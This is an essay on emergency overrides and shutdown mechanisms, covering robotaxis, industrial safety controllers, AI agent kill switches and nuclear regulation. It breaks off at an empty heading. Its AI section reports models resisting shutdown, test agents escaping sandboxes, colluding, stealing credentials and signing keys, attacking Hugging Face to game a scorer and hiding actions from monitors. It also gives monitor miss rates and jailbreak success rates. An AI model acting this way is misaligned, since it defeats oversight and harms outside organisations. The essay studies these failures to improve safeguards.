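On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark, and many Waymo robotaxis stopped at or in intersections. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they can proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a surge of requests, and the remote staff fell behind.

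Waymo said in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports that there were nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer, that people had to move about 60 cars by hand, and that one robotaxi held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

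Official accounts are less detailed. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a commission meeting, Waymo acknowledged a "small number of instances" of cars obstructing first responders. Waymo declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. The SFMTA, the city's transport agency, told the commission of three events in which robotaxis directly affected the fire department's response.

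When many cars need remote help at once, waiting for it can stop much of the fleet. Suppose 800 cars share a remote staff that can answer 600 requests an hour. On a normal day, each moving car asks for help once every two hours, which makes at most 400 requests an hour, and hardly any car has to wait. In a blackout, the rate triples to 1.5 requests an hour per moving car. The queue grows until half the fleet is stopped and waiting, because the 400 cars still moving then send 600 requests an hour, as many as the staff can answer. Each request now takes 40 minutes to reach the front.

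It may be reasonable for one car to wait for confirmation, but hundreds of waiting cars can block each other and the streets that fire engines need. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society points out that staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult when the system treats each car as independent.

The fault lay in the choice of safe state, which suited one car but not a fleet when all the cars needed help at once. Waymo paused its service and had the cars park. It then began an update that gives the cars information about power cuts so that they cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce requests for help, though a fleet-wide update can also introduce the same new mistake in every car.

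Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University wanted operators to prove they could handle an earthquake. Waymo cars were again involved in gridlock on July 4, 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) reports that the mayor then asked for statewide standards for emergencies and major events.

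### Triton: separate equipment within reach of a network

In 2017, intruders planted malicious software, later named Triton, in the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers were separate from the equipment that ran the plant, but the intruders reached them over a computer network. The controllers' internal checks detected a fault and shut down part of the plant. Nobody was hurt, and the shutdown led engineers to discover the intrusion.

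The plant nominally had the separation that engineers recommend, but people outside it could change what the safety controllers did. An intruder with that access can raise a trip's probability of failure on demand to 1 while every sensor and valve still works. If the intruder can also reach the control system, they can create the dangerous pressure as well. Multiplying the demand rate by the failure probability is then a poor measure of the risk, because the intruder controls both.

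The fail-safe design helped because the controllers responded to an internal fault by shutting down, but another intruder might not cause such a fault. The safety controllers also had a physical key switch that could block changes to their program, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes. A switch locked in the blocking position or a one-way data link out of the safety system would have been a much stronger barrier than a password.

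### Conditions for a safe override

For new machines with learned controllers, the five cases support these requirements:

- The machine should refuse to start its learned controller unless the override is active and has passed a self-test. If the two systems interfere with each other, the designers have to resolve the conflict before anyone tests the machine in public.
- An override that could itself cause a crash needs a second sensor to expose a false reading, and a third if it must keep working after one fails. Designers should also limit how far it can move the machine and how often it can repeat the action.
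- Designers should choose a safe state for each situation, including the period after a collision, and specify what must be true before the machine moves again. If a person may be trapped, someone should have to inspect the scene first.
- Operators of fleets should test what happens when every machine stops at once, with the remote staff they actually employ and with the phone network down.
- Nobody should be able to change the override's program or limits over a network. Changes should require a person at the machine with a key.
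- The safety case should state what the monitor can't detect, such as objects below a certain size. If only a learned system can recognise a hazard, designers shouldn't give its monitor the same credit as a tested relay.

Some of these requirements conflict. After Tempe and Triton, designers might want an override that nobody can switch off, but the pilots of the 737 MAX needed to switch one off quickly. A sensible compromise is to give the off switch to a trained person at the machine and make it inaccessible to both the controller and the network. A vehicle with nobody on board doesn't have that option, so its designers have to rely more on redundant sensors and on limits to what the override can do.

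## Where can the shutdown sit when the learned system is a software agent?

A software agent built on a language model runs in a loop. The model takes in text and returns text, and a surrounding program, which developers call a harness, carries out the actions specified in the text, such as a web search, a payment or a command on another computer. The harness then adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, repeating until the task ends. The model is the policy, and stopping the harness is the nearest equivalent to cutting a robot's motor power. It is a weaker stop because the same weights can run in thousands of loops at once, on computers with different owners, and a program that an agent has started elsewhere keeps running after the agent's own loop ends.

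### Levels, owners and actions

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji), published in November 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines each emergency shutdown switch for an AI system by its level, owner and action. The level is the part of the hardware, software or communications where the switch acts. The owner has technical control over that part and can carry out a shutdown order, but need not be the AI system's developer. Each level allows narrow and broad actions. On a network, the owner can block one address or cut the connections between many. In a data centre, the owner can disconnect one chip or the whole site.

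The table applies this approach to seven places where a shutdown could sit, from the weights outwards. The speeds are rough and are measured from the moment a person or program decides to act.

| Level | Owner | Speed and breadth | Can the agent's actions affect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The developer | Immediate, in every copy; changing it takes more training | Yes, the same weights produce both |
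| Classifiers and monitors | Usually the developer | Seconds if automatic; one answer or one run | Yes, through the text they read |
| Tool permissions | Whoever runs the agent | Before the next action; one tool or one agent | Yes, if it can edit the settings or find another route |
| Accounts and API access | The service that issues the credentials | Seconds to minutes; one session or a whole company | Yes, if it can obtain other credentials |
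| Network | The operator, a cloud company or the organisation under attack | Minutes; one address or a whole cluster | Yes, through any service the rules still allow |
| Computing cluster | The operator of the machines | Minutes to days; one run or every copy there | Yes, with administrator rights |
| Power | The data-centre operator | Backup supplies can delay it; everything on the site | Hardly, unless it can reach the power controls |

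API access means permission to send requests to a model, or to another service, from a program.

### Trained refusal compared with classifiers

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests and to stop when told to, mostly by rewarding those responses. This adds little or nothing to the cost of running the model, and it can cover requests that nobody wrote a rule for. But like the learned stop on the pressure vessel, the refusal can fail for the same reason as the behaviour it should prevent. Palisade Research reported in 2025 that some language models interfered with their own shutdown in tests, sometimes even when instructed to allow it.

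A classifier is a separate network that reads requests, answers or both, and blocks those it scores as dangerous. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the AI company Anthropic tested classifiers on its model Claude with 10,000 machine-written attacks designed to get dangerous help, for instance with chemical weapons. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time when Claude had only its refusal training, and 4.4% of the time when classifiers checked both requests and answers. The classifiers also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased computation by 23.7%.

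The classifiers therefore missed about 5% of the attacks that had got past the refusal training. A probability of failure on demand of 0.05 would fall within SIL 1. But attacks are not random demands, because an attacker who finds a phrasing that works can use it again. In a public challenge in February 2025, four of 339 participants got past all eight levels within a week.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a design that uses less computing and refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. That is 500 spurious refusals per million harmless requests, compared with about 3,800 extra ones for the earlier system. The new design needed a fortieth of the computing of a comparison classifier that read every full exchange. In over 1,700 hours of attempts, no attack got answers to all eight test questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. Anthropic was testing its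 own product in both papers, but the improvements are large enough that neither computing needs nor false refusals are now a good reason to leave classifiers out.

Part of the saving comes from reading the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. A simple probe calculates

score = w·h + b,

where h is a list of activations and w and b are values fitted to examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. The model has already computed h, so the probe costs almost nothing. Exchanges with a high score go to a larger classifier for a closer look.

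A probe is only partly outside the policy. Its weights are separate, and the model can't hide a dangerous topic from it just by how it phrases an answer. But h comes from the model's trained weights, so retraining the model can change what a given score means, and developers have to measure the probe again. When a probe decides what reaches the larger classifier, that classifier can't catch anything the probe clears, so a safety calculation should treat the two as dependent.

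### Monitoring a series of actions

Agents are harder to monitor than chatbots because a harmful project can consist of ordinary-looking commands. Anthropic uses AI monitors to look for sabotage by its own models. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports a test with 40 simulated attacks and ten monitoring trials. Half of the attacks were never caught, and only eight were caught every time.

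The monitors caught the other twelve attacks in some trials and missed them in others. On average, a single trial caught between 23% and 47% of the attacks, and repeating it would not help with the twenty that the monitors always missed. The attacks were designed to be difficult, so the result doesn't give a detection rate for everyday misbehaviour, but it is a reason not to let such a monitor decide alone whether an agent keeps its access.

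### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. The agents ran in sandboxes, computing environments meant to isolate them from other systems. Because the tests measured hacking ability, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers it uses for customers. Its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, some of which may have been impossible.

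Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes how about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI provided for them. About 700 of the agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them.

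The agents' training did not prevent the attack. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was out of scope and unethical, but over 90% of those active on the message board during the attack joined it. OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces some of this behaviour to earlier training. In one task, an agent broke into the place where the test environment kept the reference answer, copied the answer and earned a reward. That reward made similar behaviour more likely.

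OpenAI later reran the tests with the harness and written instructions that its customers' coding agents receive. In preliminary experiments, the tendency to compromise other systems fell to as little as 1% of its former level, or below. That is a large effect for a measure that takes little effort. But written instructions work only through the learned policy, so shutdown still depends on the model's weights.

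*Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered outside organisations' real systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a misconfigured test environment run by another company had given the models internet access, and Anthropic had deliberately turned off their cyber safeguards. The three models behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given it no warning of misconduct this severe.

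The number of incidents is a poor guide to how often the models would do this, because it could happen only in runs that had an unintended connection. The cases do show that one wrong network setting can remove the barrier that a test without classifiers depends on.

### Permissions and accounts

The business that runs an agent can usually control the agent's tools. It can let the agent read invoices but not pay them, or require approval for certain commands. OpenAI offers an "auto-review" mode for its coding agents, in which a second model checks commands that need extra permissions before the harness runs them. This reviewer can therefore stop a command before it does harm, unlike a monitor that reads records afterwards. In preliminary tests on records from the Hugging Face incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

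Stopping an agent doesn't reverse what it has already sent. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* gives the example of a payment instruction that another system may still process after the agent has stopped. It also cites guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may need to cut network access and the links between agents and the computers running their models.

This problem was more serious in the Hugging Face attack, where an agent installed a script on the company's servers that fetched new commands from a public dataset every five seconds. Other agents set up programs to send information to the message board after the agents had finished. Ending an agent's loop would have left these programs in place, so a shutdown procedure also has to find and remove whatever the agent has installed.

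An agent uses credentials, such as passwords and digital tokens, to access other services, and the service that issued them can revoke them. The software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that, according to Axios, can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then block the agent's credentials. MuleSoft claims the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

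That claim can't hold for credentials the operator doesn't know about. According to OpenAI's timeline of the incident, the company rebuilt Artifactory and revoked the agents' credentials in early July, but the agents had regained internet access by 8 July. They later found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that people had left publicly exposed. On 13 July, they stole the key that Artifactory used to sign its tokens, which let them make new administrator credentials whenever they needed them. Until somebody replaces the signing key, revoking old tokens won't stop an agent that holds it.

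IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* describes a more workable arrangement, in which each agent has permissions for one task and its own identity, separate from the identity of the person who launched it. The operator can then revoke one agent's access without locking out an employee or a whole department. The agent must not be able to tamper with the identity system.

### Networks, clusters and power

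The agents' sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but Artifactory had one so that it could fetch software packages. The agents made Artifactory send requests on their behalf. A network rule can therefore correctly block the agent's own computer and still leave a route through a permitted service. After the incident, OpenAI placed separate network controls around the sandbox and the wider cluster, and added barriers to stop programs from changing their own network limits.

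An organisation can also cut off agents on its own computers. In November 2026, the security company CrowdStrike launched a tool that ends an agent's process, prevents it from restarting and blocks its network access. Ariel Parnes of the security firm Mitiga says in the Cybernews article *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop.

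Stopping programs across a computing cluster is broader and harder to evade, provided the agents don't control the cluster. On 19 July, a later group of OpenAI's agents came close to gaining that control. The times below come from OpenAI's report and are in UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | OpenAI's security monitoring tool raised an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including sensor credentials for the monitoring tool |
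| 15:59 | Agents gained full control of a machine in the cluster |
| 16:48 | An agent created an Artifactory administrator account |
| 17:37 | OpenAI staff began stopping the test runs |

The monitoring tool raised an alert, but people took more than five and a half hours to act on it. In that time, agents obtained credentials belonging to the tool. This resembles the Triton case, in which the safety controllers were separate equipment but intruders could still reach them.

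OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes when its monitors find suspicious reasoning or actions. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If both limits had applied to the 19 July alert, staff would have paused the activity by about 13:03, before the agents read the secrets. The rule is sensible because staff stop the activity when they are unsure. OpenAI is also working on automatic termination for when nobody responds, because an hour is too long if an agent is deleting files or sending payments.

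The monitors read text that the agents can influence. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they checked contained actions that agents had successfully disguised, all on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors read. Recording commands outside the sandbox, where the agent can't write, would make the monitors rely less on the agent's account of its actions.

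Some engineers want a switch in the hardware. According to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, argued that safety software is built on the assumption that the hardware will obey a command to stop. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid authorisation. If the authorisation had to be renewed regularly, the chips would stop when renewals no longer reached them, much as a reactor's control rods drop when the power is cut. But a stolen signing key could defeat this switch too, so the body that issues authorisations would need stronger protection than Artifactory had.

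Cutting the power is the least selective option. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) points out that AI companies spread their systems over many data centres, which have backup equipment to keep them running during an outage. An operator would have to override that equipment at every site involved. Cutting the power is a reasonable last resort for one building, but a poor way to stop one agent running alongside thousands of customers' programs.

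### At which level did the agents stop?

OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, and activity dropped. Hugging Face cut the remaining access on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging Face therefore made the first deliberate, lasting stop, using controls over its own systems.

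OpenAI's shutdown began six days later, after the separate alert about its own infrastructure. It started with the test runs and moved to other levels:

- On 20 July, it removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, disabled 311 message stores and initially blocked all outbound network access from the research environment.
- By 23 July, it had reportedly shut down all work involving the family of internal models behind most of the attack, and locked down their weights.
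- On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it.
- On 29 July, it shut down another version from the same family that staff had since found.

As the version found last shows, a developer needs an inventory of copies before an emergency, because a command to shut down every copy will miss any that aren't listed.

Feldgoise and colleagues ask where an incident originates, which action would stop it with the least disruption, who owns the mechanism and how to verify that it worked. In July, OpenAI took four days after the attack became public to begin answering the first question. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected. OpenAI could stop its agents, but it didn't know that it needed to until 20 July, when it found evidence that they might be responsible.

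None of the published accounts of the Anthropic cases describes a control stopping the models during the runs. The earliest incident dated from April, and Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that Anthropic suspended all cyber evaluations on 23 July, when its review first found signs of internet access. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic later paused some training environments to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes.

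### Openly released weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and control most of the levels where a shutdown could sit. The developer's classifiers stay on its own servers, and closing a user's account has no effect on a downloaded file. The model's trained refusals come with the weights, but users can remove much of this behavior with further training.

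Cloud companies and network operators can still disconnect a copy if they know where it runs, and organisations can block it from their own systems. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security recommends this local approach in IT Brew, and compares a universal AI switch to shutting down the internet globally. Several US bills would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, but a developer's switch cannot recall weights that other people already hold. The developer's last effective control over a model whose misuse could cause severe harm is therefore the decision whether to release its weights. If the weights are stolen, the developer loses control in the same way without having chosen to release them.

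### Services that depend on the model

Shutting down a model can also cause harm. If a developer turns off a model used by 10,000 businesses because one customer's agent is out of control, the other 9,999 experience a spurious trip, and some of them may depend on the model for hospital records or network security. As with Waymo's robotaxis, an action that is safe for one machine can cause trouble when it affects the whole fleet.

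Narrow switches reduce this problem. An operator can stop the agent before its next action, block its credentials and network access, and then check for unfinished payments or programs it left running. Shutting down the whole model makes sense when the fault may affect every copy or nobody can tell which copies are involved. Security specialists in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* advise businesses to prepare for that by keeping a list of the processes that use each model and a way to run the essential ones without it.

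Few businesses seem to have tested even the narrow kind. ITPro cites a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, in which 79% had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks is a software company that sells security products, so its figure may be high. An untested agent switch deserves no credit as a safeguard, just as a plant engineer would give none to a shut-off valve that nobody had ever closed.

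## When should a changed safety requirement bind every vendor?

A regulator that discovers a new hazard can require the same equipment from every vendor, require the same result from every vendor, or let each vendor decide how to respond. The NRC used each approach on US power reactors after 1979. Its experience suggests that a regulator should require a common result when vendors share a hazard. If no test can measure that result, the regulator may also have to specify some equipment features, but it can still leave the design to the vendors.

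### Coolant pumps after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a pressurized water reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a valve that had stuck open. In this type of reactor, pumps push water at high pressure through the core and on to steam generators. The core stayed cool while the pumps ran and suffered serious damage after the operators stopped them, so the obvious lesson was to keep the pumps running.

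The NRC acted on that lesson within weeks. Its bulletins of 5 and 14 April 1979 covered reactors of this type from all three US manufacturers, Babcock & Wilcox, Westinghouse and Combustion Engineering. The bulletins required operators to keep some of the main coolant pumps running if the emergency pumps began injecting water. Stello (1982) later circulated the staff's account, in *CRGR Meeting Number 20*, to the NRC committee that reviews requirements meant for many plants.

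In July, Babcock & Wilcox reported calculations that supported stopping the pumps early. During a small leak, running pumps can increase the loss of coolant. The remaining mixture of water and steam still cools the core as long as it circulates. But if the pumps stop late, perhaps because of a power cut, the water and steam separate and leave part of the core uncovered. Stopping the pumps within about three minutes avoids this. The other two manufacturers found the same problem in their designs, and on 26 July the NRC reversed its instruction, requiring operators to stop all the pumps once the reactor had shut down and low pressure had started the injection.

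For more than three months, one mistaken instruction had applied to every make of pressurized water reactor in the country.

### Why the NRC accepted different answers

In November 1979, an NRC task force recommended an automatic pump trip if analysis showed that the pumps had to stop. The industry replied that operators had time to stop them by hand, and an NRC advisory committee wanted more study.

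Stopping the pumps also has drawbacks, because running pumps help operators when a steam generator tube breaks, as one did at the Ginna plant in New York in 1982. Without the pumps, operators at some plants have to control the pressure with relief valves that often fail to close, and steam can collect at the top of the reactor vessel. Pressure falls both when a tube breaks and when there is a small leak, so a trip based on low pressure alone may stop the pumps when they are most useful.

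The NRC settled its approach in February 1983 with Generic Letter 83-10, which had a separate version for each manufacturer. In the version for Westinghouse plants, *Resolution of TMI Action Item II.K.3.5* (1983), the NRC told each plant owner to decide case by case, taking account of the work of its owners' group, an association of companies with the same make of reactor. The letter replaced the July 1979 bulletins and allowed a manual trip under certain conditions. Owners could also leave the pumps running in a small leak with a technical justification. But every plant had to avoid core damage in small leaks, and the NRC wanted the pumps to keep running through the rupture of a single tube.

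The owners' groups then submitted their justifications for manual trips, and the NRC accepted all three.

| Manufacturer | When operators stop the pumps | NRC acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse | Each plant chooses one of three signals: coolant pressure, the coolant's margin below boiling, or the pressure difference between the reactor and the steam generators | June 1985 |
| Babcock & Wilcox | When the coolant loses its margin below boiling | May 1986 |
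| Combustion Engineering | Two pumps first, then the other two if the event is a leak | May 1986 |

The NRC's *Implementation of TMI Action Item II.K.3.5* (1985) reports the main findings of the Westinghouse owners' group. Under the cautious assumptions required for licensing, every Westinghouse plant stayed within its limits if operators stopped the pumps within two minutes of the signal. Under realistic assumptions, operators could stop the pumps at any time and the metal around the fuel would reach at most 1,255°F, far below the 2,200°F limit. Babcock & Wilcox plants had less margin. In 1982 the company told NRC staff that stopping the pumps late gave temperatures of 1,900 to 2,000°F in a realistic calculation, and it could not rule out a leak that would push the temperature over the limit. The same operator delay could therefore have very different effects in plants from different vendors.

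In two letters of the same date in 1986, one to Babcock & Wilcox plants and one to Combustion Engineering plants, the NRC left each plant to address instrument errors, pump problems and operator training. Even plants from one manufacturer could differ a lot. The staff listed 13 Westinghouse plants whose injection pumps could work against more than 2,500 psi and nine whose pumps could not reach 1,550 psi. Under the proposed pressure limit, a tube rupture was unlikely to cause an unnecessary trip at the plants with stronger pumps but probably would at those with weaker ones.

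The staff accepted manual trips even though they estimated that an operator was about six times as likely as automatic equipment to fail to stop the pumps within five minutes. A hypothetical calculation shows how this can be reasonable. Suppose that dangerous leaks occur once in 1,000 reactor-years, and that the automatic trip fails in one of every 1,000 leaks and the operator in six of every 1,000. Suppose also that tube ruptures and similar events occur once in 20 reactor-years, and that the automatic trip wrongly stops the pumps in half of them, while an operator recognises them and leaves the pumps running. Over a million reactor-years, the operator would fail in five more leaks than the automatic trip, but the automatic trip would stop the pumps unnecessarily 25,000 times. The automatic trip is then the worse choice if more than one in 5,000 of those unnecessary stops leads to an accident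 as serious as a missed leak.

The pump question also never had the highest priority. According to the NRC's *Issue 9*, the agency left it off its list of major unresolved issues because its licensing analyses of transients do not assume the coolant pumps are available.

### Reactors that fail to shut down

The NRC reached a different answer on a more dangerous failure, the anticipated transient without scram (ATWS). In an ATWS, an expected disturbance (a transient) occurs, such as a loss of the water supply to the steam generators, but the reactor protection system fails to shut the reactor down by rapidly inserting the control rods (a scram). In a pressurized water reactor, the pressure can then rise within a minute or two to a level that damages the cooling system.

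The redundant channels in reactor protection systems contained many identical parts, so NRC staff feared a common-cause failure. In 1981 the agency published three competing proposals. The staff's proposal set performance limits and required an analysis of each reactor. The second, from former chairman Joseph Hendrie, relied on a programme to keep the protection system reliable and on some added equipment. The third, from a group of 22 utilities, called for specific equipment for each type and make of reactor.

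The utilities preferred a rule that specified equipment, even though companies often complain that such rules are too rigid. Many commenters thought the staff's version would commit them to analyses of unknown cost. Minogue (1983) reports in *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram* that the most common comment was that no rule was necessary. Three of the four reactor manufacturers (General Electric, Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox) took that view.

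### The failures at Salem

On 22 February 1983, Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey, a Westinghouse reactor, failed to shut down automatically when it should have, and operators shut it down by hand. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *When Never Isn't Quite Long Enough*, staff did not realise the protection system had failed, and they restarted the reactor. Three days later the system failed again, and operators shut the reactor down after about 30 seconds.

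The control rods drop when either of two circuit breakers cuts their power. On both days the protection system sent its signal and neither breaker opened. The NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failures to poor maintenance, which had let the breakers' undervoltage devices wear out. These devices should open the breakers when they lose voltage, so the design was fail-safe if a wire broke, but a worn mechanism could still keep a breaker closed. The second breaker gave no protection because it had the same device and maintenance as the first.

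The NRC had already warned plant owners about closely related breaker problems in two bulletins and a circular between 1977 and 1981. Those warnings had not been enough, so in July 1983 the NRC required every owner to review unplanned shutdowns before restarting, test safety equipment after maintenance, and check the reliability of the shutdown system. Owners of Westinghouse and Babcock & Wilcox plants also had to connect the automatic signal to a second device, the shunt trip, on each breaker. In another bulletin, the NRC told owners to look for the same undervoltage devices in other safety systems.

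### What the rule requires of each make

In June 1984, the NRC issued 10 CFR 50.62, *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*. The rule requires every pressurized water reactor to have equipment that starts the backup water supply to the steam generators and stops the turbine. This equipment must be diverse from the normal shutdown system and independent of it, from the sensor's output to the final device that acts. Boiling water reactors, all made by General Electric, must have a diverse way to insert the control rods, an automatic trip of their recirculation pumps, and a system that injects a boron solution to stop the reaction.

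Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox reactors also need a diverse scram system because backup water and a turbine trip would often not be enough in a transient, whereas they would be in most Westinghouse transients. As the coolant heats up, it normally slows the nuclear reaction, which limits the rise in pressure, but this effect varies with the age of the fuel. NRC staff expected it to be too weak for up to half of each fuel cycle in Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox reactors, compared with 1% to 10% in Westinghouse reactors, which also generally had more capacity to relieve pressure.

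After the failures at Salem, a Westinghouse plant, the NRC staff proposed extending the diverse scram requirement to Westinghouse plants because the failures had increased their concern about causes that nobody had yet identified. Their analysis put the benefit only slightly above the cost. In December 1984 the NRC decided against the extension, which left Westinghouse plants exempt from the strictest requirement.

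The exemption was defensible, but it depended on how owners ran their reactors. The NRC's 2003 review, *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule*, warns that longer fuel cycles weaken the effect that justified the exemption. Westinghouse owners had sought approval for cores in which the effect would be too weak for up to 38% of the cycle. An exemption based on a design fact should end, or at least be reanalyzed, when that fact changes.

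### Expected and actual results

The 2003 review compares the risk the staff expected after the rule with estimates from later operating experience. The risk is the frequency of failed shutdowns that exceed the plant's limits and could melt the core. The staff set a goal of ten such failures per million reactor-years but did not make it a requirement.

| Manufacturer | Expected, per million reactor-years | Later estimate |
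|---|---|---|
| General Electric | 12 | 1.0 |
| Westinghouse | 5.8 | 0.50 |
| Babcock & Wilcox | 22 | 0.13 |
| Combustion Engineering | 22 | 0.28 |

Each figure is the product of three numbers: automatic scrams per year, the chance that the protection system fails, and the chance that the remaining equipment and operators don't limit the damage. For Westinghouse plants, the calculation went from

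4.0 × 0.000030 × 0.048 to 0.5 × 0.000021 × 0.047.

Most of the twelvefold improvement came from the first number, because plants had far fewer automatic scrams and so relied on the protection system less often. The NRC had recommended this reduction alongside the rule but had not required it. Owners had a financial reason to pursue it, since replacement power costs $500,000 for each day a plant is shut down, by the review's estimate.

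The numbers for the other two manufacturers of pressurized water reactors need more caution. The review assumed, without measuring it, that the diverse scram made the electrical part of the shutdown ten times more reliable. Its estimate for Westinghouse protection systems also leaves out Salem, because the data start in 1984. Counting Salem as one failure in 10,182 demands gives a failure probability almost five times as high. The Westinghouse result would then be about 2.3 per million reactor-years, which still meets the goal.

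The rule cost less than expected. The staff had predicted $354 million for 102 plants, including $212 million for unnecessary shutdowns triggered by the new equipment. The later estimate was $166 million, because those shutdowns cost only $24 million. The rule's requirement for reliable equipment and the staff's advice on avoiding unnecessary shutdowns probably helped.

The review estimates the benefit by multiplying the reduction in yearly accident frequency by 102 plants, 30 years and $10 billion per accident. The expected benefit was $1,238 million, three and a half times the expected cost. However, that figure assumed about four scrams a year. If plants had already reduced scrams to one every two years, the equipment would have prevented about an eighth as many accidents. Its benefit would then have been roughly $155 million, slightly less than even the lower estimate of its cost.

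The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* makes a related criticism, calling the rule "too little, too late" because other measures had already reduced the hazard. The scram figures only partly support this. Reactors still averaged about four automatic scrams in 1983, and the NRC could not know how far that number would fall. Given Salem and the large uncertainty about the protection systems, the rule was a reasonable decision in 1984. A regulator should still look first for cheap ways to reduce the demand on a safety function, since these can change the value of additional equipment.

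### What counts as diverse?

The rule left designs to the owners, so they and the NRC had to agree on what "diverse" meant. The NRC staff had already partly defined the term in draft guidance in 1983. Sensors in the new system could be the same model as the old ones if they were electrically independent. Buying circuit breakers from a different manufacturer was not enough to make the equipment that cuts power to the control rods diverse. The new system did not need internal redundancy or earthquake qualification, which kept its cost down.

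In 1988 the Brunswick plant installed a backup system for inserting its control rods. The backup system's trip units, which compare a sensor's signal with a limit, were similar to those in the plant's normal shutdown system. NRC staff objected to these trip units, and the owners' group for boiling water reactors appealed in August 1989. In *CRGR Review of Backfitting Appeals*, Taylor asked the NRC's review committee to examine the technical and legal issues because the decision would affect many plants.

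The industry argued that identical units would not necessarily fail dangerously, because a shared fault that cut their output would shut the reactor down. It considered the benefit of different units negligible and the cost substantial. The NRC (1990) rejected the appeal.

The NRC had the stronger case on safety. The industry was right about faults that remove a signal, but a shared design error could also leave every unit reading "normal". Salem had shown that devices meant to act on loss of voltage can all fail to act. The cost argument is harder to dismiss, because the benefit depends on how often trip units fail that way. The NRC could have avoided much of the dispute by stating in the rule which shared faults the backup had to survive.

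### The cost test for existing plants

A design change that costs little before a plant is built can be very expensive afterward. The NRC calls a new requirement imposed on an existing plant a backfit. Under 10 CFR 50.109, the agency must show that a backfit would substantially increase overall protection of the public or national security, and that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs. In its analysis, the agency must consider factors including downtime, workers' exposure to radiation, added complexity, and whether differences in plant type, design or age make the change less relevant.

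The NRC need not justify the cost of a change in three cases: the change brings a plant into compliance with existing rules or its own written commitments, adequate protection of the public requires the change, or the agency is redefining what counts as adequate. The first case is why disputes like the one over trip units matter. The owner must comply if "diverse" always meant different trip units, but can demand a cost analysis if the staff adopted that meaning later.

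The modern form of this test dates from 1985, a year after the ATWS rule, but the staff had already done a similar analysis. Injecting boron automatically and at a higher flow rate would have cut the ATWS risk of existing boiling water reactors by a factor of about seven, but it would have cost around $24 million per plant, largely because of downtime for installation and after any accidental injection. The NRC therefore required automatic injection in new plants, but only in those existing plants that already had it built in. A lower standard for old plants is uncomfortable, since the people living near them face the same hazard. Without a cost test, though, owners might spend money on small improvements when the same money would prevent more accidents elsewhere.

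The test would often have a different result for learned controllers. A vendor can send a new speed limit to 10,000 robots overnight, so installation costs little and most of the cost is instead in testing.

### Two safety functions in cars

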